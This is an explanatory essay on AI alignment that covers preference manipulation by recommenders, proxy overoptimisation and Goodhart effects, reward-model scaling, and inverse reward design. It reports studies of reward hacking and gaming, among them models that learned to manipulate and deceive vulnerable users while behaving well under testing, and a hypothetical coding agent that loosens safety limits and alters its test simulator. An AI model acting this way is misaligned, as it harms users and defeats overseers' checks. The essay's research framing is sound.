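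Suppose a recommender fills a user's free time each day with either books or short video clips. The user starts as a book-lover. A day of clips makes them a clip-lover from the next day, and a day of books turns them back into a book-lover.

| Cognitive state | Reward for a day of books | Reward for a day of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Book-lover | 5 | 0 |
| Clip-lover | 1 | 9 |

Over ten days, the best plan depends on whose ratings count:

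| Whose ratings count | Ten days of books | Ten days of clips |
|---|---|---|
| The initial self | 50 | 0 |
| Each day's self | 50 | 81 |
| The final self | 50 | 90 |

The 81 comes from a first day worth nothing to the book-lover, followed by nine days worth 9 each to the clip-lover. The final self rates all ten days, including the first. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, because no plan is best according to every self the user could become. Once designers decide whose ratings count, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process, if necessary by including the whole history in the state, but this doesn't help them decide whose ratings should count.

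Adding up each day's ratings also assumes that a 9 from the clip-lover means as much as a 9 from the book-lover. If we halved the clip-lover's ratings, the clips would total 40.5 and the books would win. The same problem arises when we compare two people's utilities. The two selves could also exaggerate. If the book-lover rated a day of clips at −100, ten days of clips would total −19, but the clip-lover could raise their ratings in response.

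The result also depends on how far ahead the system plans. If each day is scored by the preferences held that day, books win 10 to 9 over two days, but clips win 18 to 15 over three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for permanent changes between two selves. A system that adds up each moment's reward will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the new self's long-run average reward can be higher than the best the old self could get.

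Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve this. A system that optimizes only for the next click will show clickbait because it attracts users, even if it leaves them disillusioned later. A system that plans further ahead might avoid it.

### What current training methods reward

A recommender usually gets its reward from clicks or viewing time, which reflect what the user wants at that moment. If a company uses reinforcement learning to maximise the total over many sessions, it is roughly maximising the sum of each day's ratings, judged by the preferences the user has that day. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *real-time reward*. In the example, it favours clips. The recommender is rewarded in the same way whether it finds better material for users or makes them easier to please.

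Most recommenders in use choose only the next item, but this isn't necessarily safer than planning far ahead. Some choose that item by predicting a long-term measure, such as whether the user will keep coming back. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system can make it behave like one that plans far ahead, if its predictions are accurate enough.

A reward model can cause the opposite problem if developers learn a user's preferences once and then train a system to maximise that reward over many future conversations. This resembles *initial reward*, in which the first self rates everything. It protects the book-lover, but if the user was a clip-lover when the developers collected their data, the system will keep showing clips. If the user later drifts back to books, it will show clips until the user's preferences change again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward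 lock-in*. Retraining may not help, because a locked-in user will say they want clips.

Optimizing for initial reward can also push people away from their original preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though his later self would rate each step of that life at −10.

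Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, extend the idea of lock-in to whole populations. In their model, people's values change through random exploration, the influence of friends, the influence of a personal AI assistant, and learning from their surroundings. Leaving out exploration and friends, the change in a user's values V at each step is

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

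V is the user's current values, M is the assistant's record of them, and E is the values that would suit current conditions. V is pulled towards M with strength α and towards E with strength w. Suppose V and M are both 0 when conditions change and E becomes 1. With w at 0.1 and no assistant, the user gets halfway to the new values in 7 steps. With an assistant whose α is 0.4 and whose record never changes, the user's values settle at 0.2. If the record instead moves a tenth of the way towards the user's current values at each step, the user eventually adapts fully but takes 31 steps to get halfway.

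Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change. This follows largely from their assumption that assistants pull people towards their past values. Real assistants could also pull people towards whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy, and adapting faster would not protect users from that.

RLHF can resemble *final reward*, in which the last self rates everything, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore score well by flattering them or hiding information. Final reward can favour influence even over a single day, because a user who has just become a clip-lover would rate that day's clips at 9, while a book-lover would rate books at 5. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons with real training methods rely on simplifying assumptions. For example, if we treat a whole answer as one step, RLHF looks more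 like a system that ignores the future.

Later judgements are still worth asking for. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports a study in which people often revised their ratings of a chatbot's answers after acting on them, especially for accuracy and relevance. They had probably found out whether the advice worked, so the revisions are better evidence that people learned facts than that their preferences changed. In such cases, a later rating is more informative, provided the system hasn't manipulated the person who gives it.

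Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get good feedback from simulated users in settings where manipulation was possible. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The experiment can't show how many real people would be vulnerable, but it shows how testers could miss the problem. At the 2% rate, testers who checked the model's behaviour with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones.

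### Ways to limit influence

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment in total. Besides real-time, initial and final reward, there are five that restrict influence or choose one self as the authority:

| Notion | Whose ratings count | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | Today's self, with no planning for tomorrow | Allows quick forms of influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers consider the right one | Someone has to choose that self |
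| Natural shifts reward | The self the user would have been each day without the system | Cannot help people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each day's self, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| ParetoUD | Every self the user could become | Often allows only inaction |

Suppose the user would read books every day if the recommender didn't exist. The recommender would then recommend books under every notion in the table, except that it would recommend clips under privileged reward if the designers chose the clip-lover.

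Natural shifts reward avoids locking people into their current preferences. If the user would have come to love clips on day 6 anyway, a system optimizing this reward recommends five days of books and five of clips. But it would still push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the system. Constrained real-time reward avoids pushing him, but it would also stop an AI therapist from changing how a patient thinks.

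ParetoUD allows influence, but only through plans that every self considers at least as good as having no system. Such plans are *unambiguously desirable*, the "UD" in the name. Among them, the system chooses one that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another. A single day of clips fails because it leaves the book-lover 5 points worse off. But if the recommender found better books, worth 6 to the book-lover and 2 to the clip-lover, it could recommend them because both selves would gain.

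Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, since doing nothing always passes its test. It does recommend inaction when the selves disagree sharply, but an option can pass the test and still not be chosen. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided self, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD rejects inaction and lets the system encourage either career.

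Kanwal and Tran would instead let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to several constraints. One limits how far the person's preferences may move from a baseline, both at each step and in total. If the distance between a book-lover and a clip-lover is 1, a total limit of 3 would allow the user to spend three days as a clip-lover, while a limit of 0.5 per step would forbid even one. Another constraint requires that the person, looking back, endorse what happened. A clip-lover would endorse ten days of clips, so in this example only the first constraint protects the user. Kanwal and Tran do not specify how large the limits should be. They also accept that "no intervention" is the wrong baseline for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change.

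Measuring influence also requires a baseline. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice about three real dilemmas and fill in a values questionnaire each time. For the second dilemma, some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the others read a fixed set of considerations written by AI. The researchers had instructed the chatbots not to recommend a decision or promote any values.

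Even so, the people who chatted shifted away from values concerned with other people and towards values concerned with their own interests, such as personal success. Their shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than the readers' (about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations). So a chatbot can influence people without being instructed to, though the difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. The study compares talking to an AI with reading AI text, so we can't tell from it how people's values would have developed without AI.

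Carroll and colleagues argue that people's ratings before and after a change may not contain enough information to settle whose preferences should count. In one example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In another, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, which she doesn't want to do until she feels energetic. In both cases, the initial self rates the intervention at −100 and the changed self rates it at 100. Many people would object to what happens to Bob but welcome what happens to Diana, yet any formula that uses only these ratings must treat the two cases alike. Designers could add information about how each change happens, but they would still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

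### Paul and Pettigrew on future selves

Philosophers have studied the same problem in people's decisions about their own lives. L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences are transformative because they teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. For example, someone without children may not know what parenthood would be like for them, and can't assume they would still have the same preferences afterward. Carroll and colleagues interpret Paul as saying that there is no rational basis for deciding whether to have such experiences. Tomašev and colleagues take Paul's work as a reason not to build assistants that hold people to their current values, since this could prevent transformative experiences.

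Richard Pettigrew objected in 2019 that people can choose rationally by taking a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. To apply a simplified version of this to the recommender, let *w* be the weight on the clip-lover and 1 − *w* the weight on the book-lover. A day of books is worth 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, and a day of clips 9*w*. Clips are better if *w* is above 5/13, or about 0.38, so they are better when the weights are equal.

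Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward but doubt that people could choose the weights consistently. A book-lover might set *w* at 0.3 and plan to return to books after one day of clips. The next day, as a clip-lover, they might raise *w* to 0.7 and stay with clips. Also, the book-lover's ratings may already include a view about their future self. If they rate clips at 0 because they don't want to become someone who enjoys them, giving that future self a separate weight partly overrides this judgement. Pettigrew's proposal did not convince Paul either.

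Paul and Pettigrew also disagree about when it is acceptable to nudge someone. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew replied in 2022 that the nudge might have manipulated that later judgement, and suggested that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. The clips pass Paul and Sunstein's test but fail Pettigrew's, because the book-lover objects. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test from a single nudge to a long series of actions, but it is restrictive in the same way, since the tired Diana could veto the exercise.

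### When preferences follow a fixed schedule

Learning is easier if preferences change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who share a goal that only the person can observe. In each round, the person acts on their current preference, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. For example, a user might press one of several buttons, and an app then chooses what to show them. The preference can change every round, but the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before the first round, as if what the user wanted each day depended only on the date.

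Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for the person and the assistant that eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed rules in hindsight would have earned. One rule sets which button to press given each preference, and the other sets what to show after each button. If the best rules would average 0.8 per round, the learners will eventually average at least about 0.51. The total shortfall from this guarantee grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the shortfall per round tends to zero. If the person and the assistant agree on a code in advance, the total shortfall grows only with the square root of T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 1 − 1/e unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, turn out to be the same. The guarantee requires the person to follow a particular algorithm,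 which real users are unlikely to do.

The fixed schedule rules out the recommender that turns book-lovers into clip-lovers, because that user's preferences depend on what the system showed them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that some restriction of this kind is necessary. In the game they construct, there are ten possible preferences and nine buttons, and an adversary picks each new preference after seeing everything that has happened so far. The best fixed rules in hindsight would earn at least 0.9 per round, but the adversary can hold the learners to an average of 0.5. Even the weaker guarantee fails, since 63% of 0.9 is about 0.57.

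People don't change their preferences to defeat their assistants, so learning might still work under a more realistic assumption about how preferences respond. But the reward in each round reflects what the person wants in that round, so the objective is a version of real-time reward. An assistant could do very well by that standard and still turn people who love books into people who love clips.

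## When does optimising an estimate make things worse?

Suppose the job assistant's score agrees closely with the job-seeker's opinion across an ordinary week's adverts. But the assistant searches thousands of adverts and recommends those with the highest scores. An advert can score very highly either because the job is excellent or because the score is badly wrong about it. The more adverts the assistant searches, the more its recommendations depend on rare errors that hardly affect the score's average accuracy.

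### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible outputs of a language model, but the same numbers apply to job adverts. Each advert's score is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant, such as how enthusiastically the employer writes.

| Advert | True quality | Enthusiasm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
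| Good job, plain advert | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Average job, plain advert | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Poor job, glowing advert | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Suppose good and average jobs each make up 49% of adverts, and poor jobs with glowing adverts make up the other 2%. Score and quality are then strongly correlated, at 0.88. If the assistant picks one advert at random, the average quality is 0.74. If it looks at five and picks the highest score, the average rises to 0.84, because it usually finds a good job. But if it looks at 100, the average falls to 0.47, because there is an 87% chance that at least one is a glowing advert for a poor job, and the assistant always picks such an advert because it scores highest.

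This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. But a constant error is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

Random errors do limited damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a score that equals true quality plus unrelated noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent advantage is noise, so an offer that scores ten points above average is about five points better. The job-seeker will be disappointed, but higher-scoring offers are still better on average.

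True quality falls as the score rises only if the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring options. This can happen when a search reaches options unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in a chatbot's training data, a reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far too long to be useful. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments.

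### What happens to omitted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how leaving features out of a proxy can produce errors of this kind. In the paper's model, true utility rises with every feature of the world, and the proxy rises with each feature it includes. Improving any feature uses limited resources, and each feature has a minimum value. A machine keeps changing the world by any feasible route until the proxy is as high as possible.

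They prove that if this process settles on a state, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so it could not have been at its highest value.

Their example is a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four features, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the features start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, and none can fall below zero.

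| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early trades are worthwhile because a small cut in diversity brings a larger gain in revenue. The proxy keeps rising even when later trades are no longer worthwhile, so someone watching only the proxy could not tell when to stop.

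The theorem also covers substitute features, such as average speed used in place of commute time. Neth notes that the proof requires the proxy, but not true utility, to rise with the proxy's features. If people care only about *x* and the proxy is *y*, maximising *y* still drives *x* to its minimum. This would explain why two features that used to rise together can stop doing so once a system optimises one of them.

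Some of the model's assumptions fit certain systems much better than others. An assistant that chooses among 200 fixed job offers cannot raise a job's salary by making its staff less friendly, and the best-paid job may happen to have friendly staff anyway. An assistant that negotiates the contract is closer to the model, because it could give up holidays, training and flexible hours one at a time for a little more pay. The theorem also covers only the final state of the process, so it doesn't show how soon the harm would appear.

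### When is the minimum harmful?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving omitted features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Neth examines when it does harm, using an example with only two features, *x* and *y*, which might be happiness and beauty. True utility is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to states where

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

In the best feasible state, both features are about 3.32 and true utility is 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. Maximising it pushes *y* down to 0 and *x* up to about 4.25. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it started at (2, 2).

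Even from (2, 2), stopping earlier could have been much better. A machine that began by using up the spare resources would reach (4, 2), where true utility is 6. Gaining the last quarter of a point of *x* then lowers *y* by two points. The final state is about 2.4 points worse than the best feasible one. Neth calls this gap the *ideal proxy loss*, and it is the most that could be gained by finding and maximising the true utility function.

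Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own condition for harm is *compactness*. Ignoring the features' lowest possible values, it requires that for any level of utility, the set of states that reach at least that level within the resource limit is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the resource limit or bring utility below that level.

They prove that compactness holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy would push true utility arbitrarily low, provided an omitted feature can fall low enough. In Neth's example, if *y* could fall to −10, maximising *x* would leave true utility at about −5.7.

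Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one respect, because omitted features may not be able to fall that far. The example satisfies compactness, but someone who starts at (2, 2) still gains from the proxy. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose we replace *x* + *y* with 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* + *y*))), which ranks states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Moving from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) still lowers utility, but compactness no longer holds.

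Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best state, because it leaves every omitted feature at its minimum. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now.

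| Condition | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) | What must be determinate about true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Holds | Holds | Everything except its scale and zero point |
| Minimal Balance | Holds | Holds | Which states are best |
| Actual Balance | Holds | Fails | Which states are better than which, possibly with gaps |

A job-seeker who cannot rank two very different offers, or who denies that value comes in amounts, can therefore accept Actual Balance. They only need to be sure that their present situation is better than any they could reach with, for example, no free time.

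Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already "somewhat well-rounded", and there is often a reason for the way things are. That seems right for someone with a decent job, but less so for someone who has been unemployed for a year and has little to lose. They might gain from an assistant that maximises only salary, like the world that starts at (2, 2). Given the theorem, Actual Balance also comes close to restating the conclusion, but it is still useful because it identifies a question people can answer about their own case.

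Minimal Balance can also fail when an omitted feature uses a lot of resources and matters little. Suppose true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy is *y*, and *x* uses up resources eight times as fast as before. The best state then has *x* at zero, and maximising the proxy leads directly to that state.

### How much information would a safe objective need?

Losing all your holidays in exchange for a higher salary is bad but not catastrophic. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies when optimising a proxy would be catastrophic. It considers *consequentialist* objectives, which reward a system only for the outcome, not for how it acts. It assumes the designer fixes the objective before the system learns about its environment.

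Their definition of catastrophe uses two benchmarks. The *contemporary value* is the best expected result of behaviour chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best expected result of a highly capable system maximising a reward function that contains no information about those preferences. A robot controlled by such a system might rearrange the world to match an arbitrary pattern.

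Marklund and colleagues consider settings where the primordial value is much lower than the contemporary value. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold between the two. Causing such a catastrophe requires competence. In their example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This makes a huge blackout much more likely.

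A designer could forbid both of these tricks, but there may be far too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues measure the difficulty by how many bits of information about the true reward function the proxy must contain to keep the expected result above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. *D* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares a yes-or-no event whose probability is the safety threshold with one whose probability is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation.

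A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, only 1% are safe, and the designer wants the system to reach a safe one 90% of the time. In that case,

*D* = 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.99) ≈ 5.5 bits

That would be enough if the designer knew which outcomes would be attainable. If each outcome has a one in a thousand chance of being attainable, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in each of about a thousand situations, which takes at least 5,500 bits. If the chance is one in a billion, it takes at least 5.5 billion bits. A comparison between two options gives at most one bit, so the designer would then need at least 5.5 billion comparisons.

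Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete history of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient plan might have to list millions or billions of them. But the requirement depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. With the figures in the simplified version, even the one-in-a-billion case requires only about 700 megabytes.

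Several of the theorem's assumptions are open to dispute. The least realistic is that each outcome's reward is independent of every other's, so that learning how bad a blackout would be on Monday wouldn't help you predict how bad one would be on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that share a reward. The same formula then applies, with *p* as the chance of reaching a group. They argue that *p* could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. However, "nobody loses power" describes a vast number of outcomes that differ in other ways, and a capable system could usually reach one of them. If people's values generalise that broadly, *p* is much larger and the bound is much smaller.

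The theorem also assumes that what a system can achieve in an environment is unrelated to what people value. This is doubtful where people have built the environment to make good outcomes easy to reach, as they have with power grids. Another assumption is that the system knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of a proxy that nobody revises. Companies usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters, so the model may not be maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems are safe.

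They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. Suppose the system maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from uninformed behaviour

where λ sets the optimisation pressure. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some value of λ for which the expected result is better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed ways of behaving may turn out to be better than others. When λ is small, the proxy shifts the choice slightly among behaviours that are already fairly safe, much as looking at five adverts was better than looking at one or 100. The proof doesn't show how to find the right λ, and the improvement could be very small.

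### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

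One of their methods was *best-of-n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As *n* grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, following the formula

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

The distance *d* measures how far selection has shifted the mix of answers from the original, and *d*² is roughly log(*n*) − 1 when *n* is large. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2, or about 150 answers, and returns to its starting level at *d* = 4, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log *d* replacing the last *d* in the formula. Larger proxies had a smaller β in both cases, so they could withstand more optimisation.

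The experiment probably understates the problem for real users, because it measured how far the proxies differed from the gold model's labels but not how far human labels differ from what people want.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar deterioration in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation decreased when the reward model was retrained as the language model changed, but that the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

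*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment, run to find out how much adding data would help. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons varied from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the paper records the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers.

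This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. If the gain were exactly proportional to this square root, going from 600 to 360,000 comparisons would raise it by only 41%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact curve.

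Aouad and colleagues also derive how much optimisation a given amount of data supports. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from roughly ten times as many answers. In their theoretical model, optimising further wastes effort but does no harm, because the proxy gives each answer its average true reward given the data, and choosing the highest average cannot make the expected result worse. Trained reward models have no such guarantee, and their scores may be systematically too high for the answers an optimiser selects.

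Optimisation can also exploit a score without further training. Wahi describes a system that had to identify defects and explain its reasoning to an AI judge. A change to its prompt raised the pass rate of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects did not improve.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to look for such shortcuts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test of tool use in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning. This is only one pair of models on one test, and the survey warns against inferring a general trend from comparisons between models.

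The closest match to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem comes from models trained on rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a model to satisfy rubrics for medical answers, using a strong AI model to check each criterion. Three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them.

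The main problem was what the rubrics left out, so better checking would not have solved it. Mahmoud and colleagues list factual precision, relevance and conciseness among the qualities that can decline as a model satisfies more of the rubric criteria. Conciseness is an obvious candidate for the trade-off in the theorem, since an answer can often meet another criterion by getting longer. The judges were language models, not doctors, so the result doesn't establish which answers would have been better for patients.

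## Should a system read a stated objective as a command or as evidence?

Suppose a job-seeker tells the assistant to maximise salary, and it bargains away all their holidays. The assistant has followed the instruction exactly, but it treated the instruction as a definition of a good job when it could have treated it as evidence of what the job-seeker wanted. The job-seeker wanted more money and was probably picturing ordinary job offers, where nobody needs to add that holidays matter.

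People routinely treat what others say as evidence of what they mean. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to reward functions. It proposes that a machine should treat the reward function its designer wrote as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Inverse reward design is the task of inferring the true reward from the written one.

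### The robot and the lava

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects the terrain to be grass and dirt, so she rewards the robot for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then meets lava. Alice never thought to penalise lava, so a robot that maximises her reward literally may drive straight into it.

The inference assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are designing for:

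P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward the robot would earn in the training environment by following the written reward. β sets how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. The robot turns these values into probabilities by dividing each one by their sum over all the rewards the designer could have written.

Suppose Alice could write only two rewards, one that sends the robot around the grass and one that sends it across. If she dislikes robots on her grass, going around is truly worth 2 points more. If she doesn't mind, the shortcut is worth 1 point more. With β at 1, she would write the grass-avoiding reward 88% of the time in the first case and 27% of the time in the second. Bayes' rule combines this with the robot's earlier beliefs:

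P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The result is called the *posterior*. If the robot initially assigned the two cases equal probability and Alice wrote the grass-avoiding reward, the probability that she dislikes robots on grass rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%.

Her reward provides no such evidence about lava. The training environment had none, so V is the same whether lava is harmless or disastrous, and Alice would have been equally likely to write the same reward either way. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore don't change. Different rewards can produce the same behaviour, which is a nuisance when an observer is trying to learn someone's goals from their behaviour. Here the ambiguity is useful, because the robot can use it to identify which parts of the written reward it shouldn't trust.

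The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose the direct route is worth 6 if lava is harmless and −14 if it isn't, while a detour is worth 2 either way. If the robot assigns a 10% probability to lava being harmful, the direct route has an expected value of 4, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible true rewards from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

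When a robot picks the route with the best worst case, its choice can depend on the reference point from which reward is measured. Suppose route A is one point better than route B under one sampled reward and one point worse under another. If reward is measured relative to B, A's worst case is −1 and B's is 0, so the robot picks B. If it is measured relative to A, those values are swapped and the robot picks A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best. They expect the right choice of reference point to vary by situation.

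### Results in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also included 5% lava. They measured how often each robot drove into the lava.

In one version, the robot could identify lava, but the designer had not considered lava. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass, so a robot that relied only on the first would drive towards the lava. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. It avoided lava reliably in these simple versions and did much better than a robot that followed the written reward literally.

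Two harder versions removed the terrain labels, so the robot received only 50 numbers describing each square. When the designer's reward was a formula fitted to those numbers, the results were similar. When a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The main drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things, such as a giant pot of gold that Alice hadn't anticipated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

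In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues developed this suggestion. In their example, Alice is buying a flight. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid travelling overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight from today's list, a nonstop one for $7, and doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The original method can't be used to infer how she feels about them, because her final reward shows only which flight she likes best. In the new method, she chooses between two reward functions, one of which would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her answer shows that she would pay extra to fly by day.

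In simulations, answers to as few as five of these small questions led to better choices in new situations than the original method did. A model of a designer, rather than real people, gave the answers. The questions also can't reveal the value of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so they wouldn't have helped with the lava.

### Learning while helping

A written reward is only one source of evidence about the true objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) generalises the idea to an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the person knows which of a set of possible reward functions is the true one. The machine assigns a probability to each and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. Since both benefit when the machine understands the goal, the person has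 a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn.

Reading a stated objective as evidence also gives an assistant a reason to let the person overrule it. Suppose a job offer expires tonight, and the assistant can accept it, let it lapse, or wake the job-seeker and ask. The assistant assigns a 70% probability to the job being worth 10 to the job-seeker and a 30% probability to it being worth −10, compared with letting the offer lapse.

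| Assistant's action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Accept | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 |
| Let it lapse | 0 |
| Ask someone who is always right | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Ask someone who is right 90% of the time | 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 3 = 6 |
| Ask someone who is right 60% of the time | 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 3 = 3 |

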